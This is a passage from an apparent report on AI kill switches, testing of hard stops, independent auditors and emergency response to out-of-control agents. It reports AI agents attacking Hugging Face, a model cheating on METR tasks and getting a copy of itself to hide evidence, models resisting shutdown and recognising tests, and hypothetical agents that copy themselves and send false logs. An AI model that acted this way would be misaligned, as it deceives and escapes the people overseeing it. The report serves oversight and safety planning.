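| One reading above 4 | About 1 every 3 weeks | 6 minutes |
| One reading above 5 | About 1 every 6 to 7 years | 44 minutes |
| Two readings in a row above 3 | About 1 a year | 6 minutes |

Waiting for two high readings in a row catches this fault as quickly as a limit of four standard deviations, with far fewer false alarms. However, the figures assume that readings are independent. Real readings often stay high together, for instance on a hot afternoon, which would make false alarms more common under the two-reading rule. Much real data also has more extreme values than a bell curve.

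The operator should first run the breaker for several weeks without letting it stop anything, and count how often it would have tripped. Even then, a statistical trigger is better suited to alerting staff or reducing the agent's battery limit than to shutting the agent down. Full suspension should depend mainly on events that almost never have an innocent explanation, such as the use of a decoy password.

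### Who can stop the system

An operator needs to list in advance who may stop the system, how to reach them at any hour, and which mechanism each controls. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that the organisation with technical control over a stop may not be the one that developed or owns the technology. It recommends finding the least disruptive stop that would end the incident and deciding how to verify that it worked.

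Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, arrange the possible responses on a ladder from monitoring to cutting a data centre's electricity. Several of their steps would apply to the grid agent, starting with the narrowest:

| Stop | Who controls it | What else it affects | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block commands at the gateway | Grid operator | Nothing | The agent has another route |
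| Revoke credentials | Grid operator or cloud provider | Programs that share them | The agent has credentials nobody knows about |
| Cut off the operator's access to the model | Developer | The operator's other uses of the model | The agent switches to another model or copy |
| Disable the model for everyone | Developer | Every customer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre company | Other customers there | The company is unwilling or unreachable |

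Forced disconnection of networks or power would come after these steps and would need the authorities or other companies to act.

Klaassen and Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would trigger them. The annex has a similar problem, because its wording doesn't make clear whether one authorised person can use the hard stop alone or two must act together.

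Requiring two people makes it more likely that a necessary stop comes too late. Suppose three people on the list are on duty overnight, and each has a 70% chance of answering and agreeing to stop the system in time. If their responses are independent, the chances of a stop are:

One person is enough: 1 − 0.3^3 = 97.3%

Two people must act: 0.7^3 + 3 × 0.7^2 × 0.3 = 78.4%

The two-person rule would miss 21.6% of necessary stops, eight times as many as the one-person rule. But under the one-person rule, a single person could stop the system by mistake or out of malice, and an attacker would need to steal only one login. If each of the three people had a 1% chance a year of causing a wrongful stop, the one-person rule would lead to a wrongful stop in about 3% of years, whereas two people would rarely make the same mistake at the same time.

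The number of people needed to stop a system should depend on how much harm a wrongful stop would do. Wrongly stopping the grid agent would lead to a few hours of manual work, so one person should be enough. If an AI system adjusts ventilators in a hospital, an abrupt stop could kill patients. The hospital could let any listed person move the system to its safe state, with the ventilators on settings that a clinician has chosen, and require two people for anything more drastic, such as cutting off every ward's access.

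Neither rule helps if the people on the list decide not to act, as happened at OpenAI in June 2026, when on-call staff let an evaluation continue. The company should tell them they can stop the system without proving something is wrong, and should not punish anyone for an honest false alarm. Managers responsible for the deployment's revenue should not be able to overrule a stop before an independent review.

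### Testing the stop

A hard stop can break without anyone noticing, because staff rarely use it. Suppose it develops a hidden fault once every five years on average, and staff discover the fault only at the next test. With tests every 90 days, the fault lasts an average of 45 days, so the stop is unavailable about 2.5% of the time:

45 ÷ (5 × 365) ≈ 0.025

Monthly tests would reduce this to about 0.8%. The operator should also test the stop after every change to the agent, the gateway or their connections. Knight altered its unused function in 2005 without retesting it, and because of that change the function could not detect a completed order seven years later.

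Quarterly tests provide little evidence of how reliable the stop is. As with the planted tests of approvers, ruling out a 10% failure rate takes 29 successes in a row, or about seven years of quarterly tests. Automated tests of individual parts can run much more often. For example, the operator could create a dummy credential every night, revoke it and check whether the gateway still accepts it.

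The full test should resemble a real emergency. The operator could choose a mild night with plenty of spare capacity, let the agent queue several harmless commands, and have somebody press the switch without warning the shift. Staff would measure the time until the last command took effect at the batteries, because a message that the agent has stopped may be wrong. They could also start an extra copy of the agent beforehand, leave it off the official inventory, and check whether the switch stops it too.

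OpenAI's response in July shows why the test should include finding every copy. By 23 July, the company had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was receiving little traffic. OpenAI is now developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of agent, task or workload.

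### Keeping records and approving a restart

A fast stop can destroy evidence if it wipes the agent's memory or deletes temporary files. The operator should therefore copy records continuously to storage that the agent cannot read or change, so nobody has to delay the stop to save them. The records should include the agent's instructions, notes and commands, the credentials it used, the model version, and who stopped the agent and when.

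Preserved files helped OpenAI connect its investigation to Hugging Face's. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in. But leftover files can also help an attacker. The signing key that agents recovered on 19 July was in a part of OpenAI's software server that anyone with network access could read without logging in.

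Restarting should be harder than stopping. OpenAI's quick restart in early July let the agents get back onto the internet by the next day. After the second stop, on 20 July, OpenAI reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. By 18 August, according to OpenAI, many workloads involving its Astra model were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The company had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. These delays and the extra computing are a reason for someone outside the project to approve the restart, since the project team will want to resume as soon as possible.

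Before a stopped agent restarts, the independent approver should see evidence that staff have found the cause, reproduced the failure and shown that the repair prevents it. Staff should also have replaced the agent's credentials and retested the stop. A market circuit breaker can restart trading after 15 minutes because the pause gives people time to reconsider, but waiting doesn't repair a faulty agent. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger. Once approved, the grid agent could run with a 10 MW limit for a week before returning to 50 MW.

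The review also has to establish what stopped the system. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed, and operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators discovered that the automatic shutdown had also failed three days earlier. An operator had used the manual switch at almost the same moment, so nobody noticed the failure, and the plant restarted with the fault still there.

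Repairs can also be too narrow. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when staff mistakenly left test data in a live trading system. The firm added safeguards to that system but did not check whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Whoever approves a restart should ask where else the same kind of failure could happen.

### Copies and open weights

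A hard stop ends one deployment, but the same model may be running elsewhere. The developer of an open-weight model can stop offering it on its own servers but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

Deployers of open-weight models can still stop their own copies. If the grid operator ran such a model on its own machines, its gateway, credentials and switch would work as before. Deployers should therefore be required to build a hard stop whatever kind of model they use. The developer can prevent all later uses only before it releases the weights, so any assessment of catastrophic risk has to come before the release.

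Closed models can also end up beyond the developer's control. In an invented case from Colgan and colleagues, a firm licenses a closed model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented data centre. The resulting agent breaks into hundreds of organisations and sends the firm false logs. The developer cannot stop it because the licence gives the developer no control over the modified agent or its hardware. Colgan and colleagues also note that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a copy could be hosted in many more places. A developer that licenses its weights could use the contract to require a hard stop and reserve the right to trigger it.

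A capable agent might also copy itself or start other agents without permission. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents at AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It judged that such a deployment would not have survived a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down, but expected survival to become substantially more plausible within months. OpenAI's experience in July fits the judgement about survival, since the company did stop its models, although the last known version ran until nine days after the main response began. Some models have also resisted shutdown in tests, which is another reason to keep the switch outside their reach.

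### When people depend on the system

In June 2026, a US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, almost immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The order used export-control powers and covered access by foreign nationals. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered this use of the powers legally plausible. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, a much broader stop than the order required. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), it did so because its access controls at the time could not limit Fable 5 to US citizens.

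On 26 June, the government allowed a limited group of vetted users to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, 2026). During the shutdown, customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm advised companies to consider what business continuity measures they needed. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for one.

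A fallback plan has to cover interruptions that last weeks as well as those that last minutes. In the first seconds after the grid agent stops, the conventional automatic controls keep supply and demand in balance. Over the next two hours, staff replace the power from the batteries. For the rest of the day, they prepare the schedule themselves, using the weather forecast and recent demand. If the agent is still unavailable a week later, the operator could return to its older forecasting software or use another model it has already tested.

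The fallback model should not share the main model's weaknesses. A second model from the same developer would have helped in June 2026, but it would not help if the developer's whole service failed. An open-weight model on the operator's own machines would keep working in both cases, since no developer can withdraw it. But the operator would have to maintain it and put it through the same assessment as the main model, because a fallback with access to the batteries could also cause harm.

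Staff also need enough capacity to do the system's work when it is stopped. Suppose a hospital reads 400 scans a day with the help of an AI system, and its radiologists can read only 250 without it. A one-day stop leaves 150 scans unread, and a 19-day stop leaves 2,850. The hospital has to decide beforehand which patients come first and where to send the rest. It may also need to employ more radiologists than it uses on a normal day, which reduces the savings from the AI system.

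A good fallback makes it easier to decide to stop the system. Gruetzemacher argues that in larger emergencies, decision-makers are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they expect the damage to be manageable. Similarly, a hospital manager who thinks patients will die without the system will hesitate to switch it off, even when it may be giving dangerous advice. The hospital should therefore practise working without the system before deploying it, and run the fallback for a full shift during each 90-day test. If staff cannot keep patients safe for that long, the hospital should reduce its dependence on the system before giving it any more work.

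## Having outsiders check the safeguards

A company that tests its own hard stop has an incentive to conclude that it works, because a failed test means delay and expense. In independent verification, people outside the company's control check its safety claims and controls. In 2026, this was mostly voluntary. AI companies chose their checkers, agreed with them on what they could see, and kept some control over what the checkers published.

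### What an outsider examines

A complete check covers the model's dangerous capabilities, the strength of its safeguards, whether the company follows its own rules, and whether approvals and the hard stop work in a drill. One organisation can rarely do all of this. For the grid agent, only the developer can let evaluators test the model with its safeguards removed, and those evaluators will never see the operator's gateway. The operator therefore needs the evaluators' report on the model version it uses, and its own auditor to check the gateway, the approvals and the hard stop.

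OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways outsiders can assess a model. Independent laboratories run their own tests on early versions, sometimes with safety measures removed. Specialists such as biologists try realistic tasks with the model and score how much it would help an expert or a novice. When an experiment is too expensive to repeat, outsiders review the method instead. OpenAI used this kind of review before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models. It had retrained the models to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them, and it changed the experiment after the reviewers commented.

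Outsiders need evidence from inside a company to judge whether it follows its own rules. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A capability test has to match the claim it supports. For example, a test showing that a model cannot break into a bank by itself does not show that it cannot help a burglar who already has a password. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state in their reports the claim a test is meant to support.

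The auditor should choose the hour of a drill and keep part of the scenario secret. At the grid operator, the auditor could run the full test of the hard stop and send planted requests to the approvers, instead of relying on the operator's own results.

### Before release, at intervals or all the time

A test before release gives customers and the public some evidence before they start to rely on a model. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating:

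| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR did not change its conclusions because of that review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

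Testing a finished model also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as the model.

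A periodic audit can cover those procedures. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, working from fuller versions than the public sees. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for example, assessed whether Anthropic had given enough information and analysed it rigorously. It found the evidence generally clear, but noted that more analysis would help in some places. But a company can prepare for an audit, and a lot can change before the next one.

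Outsiders who work inside the company full-time can follow a training run as it happens, look into an incident while the records are fresh, and hear from staff about problems that nobody wrote down. These embedded assessors also see the company's secrets every day, so companies have been slower to accept them.

### The arrangements of late 2026

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian news article, reports that METR's team has company laptops, office space, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. The company is also working with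 SecureBio and Accenture on narrower terms.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other two, with METR and with Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

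| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, with tools like those of Anthropic's risk teams | No veto; redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence |
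| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind; a second study of monitoring tentatively agreed | Versions of the model, test results and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI may request redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models and their written reasoning | As for METR, and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
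| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

The subjects OpenAI announced for these assessments do not include a shutdown drill, so the assessments may reveal little about how quickly the company could halt its agents.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refuses. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends.

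Assessors' access to employees is also disputed. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved beforehand. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who thinks a manager is hiding a problem may not want to come forward under these rules. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to talk to other employees.

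Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Anthropic's written terms appear less restrictive. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures, and METR may publicly criticise the redactions. But Anthropic had broader redaction rights over the high-access study METR published three weeks after the announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other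 AI developers". METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk and a list of what was missing, but readers cannot check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that someone could exploit the same day. But the agreement should set a deadline, or a slow repair could keep a finding secret indefinitely.

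### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Both work on the premises and see internal records, but their legal positions are very different. In the United States, an examiner of a national bank may look into all its affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank cannot choose its examiner or end the examination, and the regulator can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers.

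METR has none of these powers. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. If METR decided that a training run was too dangerous, it could warn Anthropic's leaders and publish its conclusion, but it could not stop the run.

METR has one advantage over bank examiners because it can publish findings, while their reports on individual banks are normally confidential. Legal powers also achieve little if supervisors don't use them. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but did not make the bank fix them in time. Some proposals would give government examiners legal powers over AI companies. Until one becomes law, "embedded assessor" describes METR's role more accurately than "examiner".

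### California's bills on auditors

California legislators have proposed two bills to settle who may call themselves an AI auditor. Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) would set up a public register of independent auditors, and Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) would create a commission to write the standards they apply. Neither was law on 1 July 2026, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) heard SB 813. The Senate had passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7, but the bill would take effect only if AB 1405 did too.

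The commission would write standards at two levels. The minimum level would test whether a system meets the California laws that apply to it. The advanced level would test whether it goes well beyond those laws, follows the best emerging practice and achieves good results in use. The advanced level is meant for "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state's Business and Consumer Services Agency would designate for their proven expertise. The commission would write the criteria for choosing these auditors, who would have to be able to assess a system in operation, foresee how people might misuse it, and judge whether it needs continued monitoring.

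The grid agent might pass at the minimum level only because few laws apply to it. The advanced level would cover the more important question of whether its risk is acceptable, given that it could black out a city.

Under SB 813, an auditor could lose its registration for misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records or failure to follow the standards. But the bill would not require any company to hire an auditor, and failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable. An earlier draft of SB 53 required an annual audit, but legislators removed that provision. Illinois has since enacted an annual audit requirement that starts in 2028.

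Under the June 2026 text, the governor would appoint five of the commission's seven members: two business representatives, an academic, and one representative each for civil society and workers. The other two would be the state's attorney general and the president of its accountancy board. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to let legislative leaders make two appointments. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The objection is fair, since none of the members would have to know anything about electricity grids, for example. The committee's staff suggested specialist working groups, which would help if the commission followed their advice.

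### What outside checks have found

Outside researchers have repeatedly found fixable weaknesses in AI companies' monitoring. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in which researchers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor a company's own agents, one at Anthropic in March 2026 and one at OpenAI that METR reported in October. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities at each company. At OpenAI, they also discovered that when testing began, nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models.

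Outside reviewers have also disagreed with a company's judgement. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

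METR's access to the private version of that report also showed that Anthropic had sounded surer in public than it was. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference in confidence.

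These checks all concerned developers. None tested whether a deployer, such as a power or water company, could stop the agent it was running.

### Too few auditors, and who pays them

Business groups opposing AB 1405 called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked agreed procedures and rules of conduct. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which broadly supports California's approach, also concludes that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Funding is less of a problem than it was, with METR raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It is harder to find people who can both test an advanced model and spot how the test might mislead them.

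Auditing a deployment does not always require AI specialists. An engineer who inspects conventional grid controls can check whether an AI agent has a network route to a high-voltage switch, or whether a revoked credential still works. If governments required audits of deployers, they could start with these checks and reserve the scarce AI specialists for testing models.

An auditor paid by the company it audits may soften its findings to keep the client. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. A company can still decide not to invite a critic back. In a June 2026 framework, Anthropic suggested paying evaluators from a pooled fund so that they stay financially independent of any one developer. For this to work, someone other than the developer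 should also choose the evaluator.

Ties other than money can also make an assessor less independent. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before engaging it, and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but an assessor that a client might buy still has a possible reason to please that client. OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

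### Secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence private. A full description of a monitoring system would help an attacker evade it, and details of training methods would help competitors. Each evaluator with access gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its paid model access. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case.

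Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the evaluators. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they would not have to trust its judgment on every difficult question. Publication would also make it easier to tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra, who helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

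When evidence has to stay private, someone with authority should still see it. Transluce's complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than leaving it with the team under review, but the committee is part of OpenAI's governing structure, so a regulator bound by confidentiality would be more independent.

### Models that recognise tests

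A model may behave better when it realises that someone is testing it. Suppose it breaks a rule in 5% of cases when it thinks nobody is watching, never does so when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of tests. The assessor will measure:

0.10 × 5% = 0.5%

The true rate in use would be ten times higher. Running more tests of the same kind would make the wrong figure more precise.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about how it was being evaluated. OpenAI had also reported that the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared such incidents. METR would be more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to hide them. Finding out whether the model had improved or was hiding its faults would take deep access to the company's systems, which a test before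 release does not provide.

Embedded assessors can look for the difference in records of real work, in earlier versions of the model, and in its internal workings. The problem matters less for controls outside the model. If the grid agent has no route to a high-voltage switch, an auditor can confirm this even if the agent knows about the audit.

### Audits of paperwork

An auditor can confirm that a company has a policy, a committee and a signed certificate without learning whether its safeguards work. Knight Capital's chief executive had signed the required certificate less than five months before the firm's trading disaster. Many of the promises AI companies make are also too vague for an auditor to show that they were broken. Cotra argues that companies' claims about loss of control are mostly too imprecise to verify, so outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence.

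For a deployer, much of that evidence is straightforward to collect. Suppose 1% of the grid operator's approvals were defective, for example because two approvers had shared a login. If the auditor checked 299 approvals at random, the chance of finding at least one defect would be:

1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 95%

Sampling the records cannot reveal an action that was never recorded. The auditor should therefore compare the battery meter readings with the gateway's log and ask the operator to explain any change in output that has no matching command.

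### Evidence to ask for

The auditor of a deployment like the grid agent should ask for at least this much:

- For the model, the outside evaluators' report on the exact version in use, including what they asked to see and did not get.
- For the decision on whether the deployment qualifies, the path from its access to mass harm, the experts' first-round scores, and every change to its tools since then.
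- For permission limits, a list of credentials and network routes taken from the live systems, and the results of attempts to exceed each limit.
- For human approval, a random sample of decisions with what the approvers saw, and the results of all planted tests, including the ones they missed.
- For monitoring, the share of the agent's activity that it covers, and a report from someone who tried to evade it.
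- For the circuit breaker, a record of every trip and false alarm, and a test in which somebody cuts the monitoring signal.
- For the hard stop, a drill at an hour the auditor chooses, timed at the equipment, with one copy of the agent missing from the inventory.
- For restarts, proof that staff reproduced and repaired the fault, and the name of the person outside the project who approved the restart.
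- For the fallback, the staffing and results of a full shift without the agent.

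## Preparing for emergencies a company cannot contain

A company's hard stop cannot shut down copies of its agent running on other organisations' servers, and the company cannot order anyone to disconnect them. A government may be able to order this, at least within its own borders, but its officials probably won't know how the model works or where else it might be running. The company and the government need to agree in advance on how they will help each other in an emergency, while they still have time to resolve disagreements.

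### What to arrange beforehand

The simplest preparation is an emergency phone line that someone answers at any hour. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed a staffed government hotline and a US unit for AI emergencies. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers of frontier models to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the "national security case" that the developer prepared before release. If the developer had claimed that the model could not escape its sandbox, an escape would count as an incident even if it harmed nobody.

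Companies and governments also need shared severity levels. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Because nobody had agreed what would make this a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

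*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. There is also no settled definition of "loss of control". Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and found that some definitions implicitly cover failures already occurring in current systems, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent ones. Officials could avoid this disagreement by basing thresholds on facts they can check, such as how many organisations the incident affects, whether copies of the AI are still running, and whether anyone has managed to stop one.

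Somebody must also have the authority to act. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* recommends emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds and named leaders. It summarises a meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries at the Athens Roundtable, an AI governance conference held in London in December 2025. The recommendations had notable support but were not a consensus. Participants also noted that government AI safety institutes have technical experts but no enforcement powers, while regulators have those powers but too few experts. The Future Society suggests linking the two formally but keeping their roles separate, because companies might stop giving the institutes voluntary access to their models if the roles were combined.

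An emergency could also disrupt communications. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which AI agents spread through the world's digital systems. Participants in one exercise pointed out that such agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications network too. Responders therefore need a separate channel, a printed contact list, and a way to confirm who is calling, since AI can imitate a minister's voice.

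### Gruetzemacher's framework

Gruetzemacher proposed a plan in May 2026 for responding once an AI system is out of control. Its first step is to determine whether people could regain control, though only through extreme sacrifice, or could not regain it at all. If they could, they need a response plan. If not, no response would work, so the only useful measures are those taken beforehand to prevent the situation.

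The next question is whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. An accident calls for automatic circuit breakers, because the harm should stop once the agents are disconnected from one another. If the system is adversarial, the response should escalate through measures that each need approval at a higher level than the last. Each measure would stay in place until checks showed that the threat was gone.

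The last step is to choose one of three severity classes.

| Class | Effect on infrastructure | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most, disruption of one data centre | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools that counter the system |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on data centres, networks or robots | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns and denial of computing power, coordinated between countries |
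| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and production, with catastrophic side effects |

These classes describe how much infrastructure people must restrict, which may differ from how much harm the AI system has done. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an agent in a single data centre spreads malicious software before staff terminate it. The damage could be large, but the incident stays in Class 0. The Hugging Face attack would probably be in Class 0 too. Officials would need a separate scale for harm, or they might mistake an incident that is easy to stop for a minor one.

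Automatic breakers also don't suit every accident. Gruetzemacher counts it as an accident when people depend on AI for years and lose the skills to manage without it, but no breaker would trip during that gradual loss. Gruetzemacher considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm could shut down a country's infrastructure. A government cannot let a breaker suspend its national network before anyone investigates, as a grid operator can with a single agent.

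Somani and colleagues treat detecting and verifying a loss of control as a main problem, one that Gruetzemacher leaves out. They recommend agreed criteria for detection, better tests of models, tracking of computing resources, and regular training in escalation. The Athens report deals more with institutions and who would be in charge. A planner could combine the three, but would still have to choose the numerical thresholds.

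### Removing the threat

Containment stops a system from operating freely but may leave it intact. Copies could stay inactive on ordinary devices and restart when the networks return, and they might have learned from the failed first attempt. Gruetzemacher therefore adds a second stage, threat neutralization, which people must complete before they lift the restrictions.

After an accident, removing the AI system could be as simple as disabling the mechanism that let the agents coordinate. Systems would then restart in a restricted "safe mode" while staff checked them. An adversarial system is much harder to remove because it may hide, or try to persuade or deceive the people looking for it. One idea is to release another AI system to find and remove it. Vermeer, a RAND scientist, calls such tools speculative and warns that people could lose control of the second system as well. The surest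 method is to replace the affected equipment, which could take months.

The time spent finding every copy of an AI system can account for most of an emergency's cost. Suppose a network shutdown costs $1 billion a day, and responders contain the system in two days but need another 12 to find every copy. The search would account for $12 billion of the $14 billion total. Keeping clean backups and lists of machines might therefore save more money than containing the system faster.

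### An agent in three countries

Suppose a US security company uses an agent, built on an open-weight model, to look for flaws in its customers' software. The agent obtains stolen accounts at three cloud companies and starts 60 copies of itself on rented servers, 20 each in Ireland, Singapore and Brazil. The copies begin breaking into hospital computers.

In the first hour, the companies and hospitals can act fastest. The security company uses its hard stop, which ends the original agent but none of the copies. The model's developer can't withdraw an open-weight model. The security company's duty officer phones the three cloud companies, which can suspend the accounts under their own terms of service, and the hospitals disconnect the affected machines. The cloud companies in Ireland and Singapore act at once, but the night staff in Brazil want proof that the call is genuine. That leaves 20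 copies. If they can double every 12 hours using more stolen accounts, there will be 60 again in about 19 hours:

20 × 2^(19/12) ≈ 60

A contact whom the Brazilian company had already verified could have prevented this.

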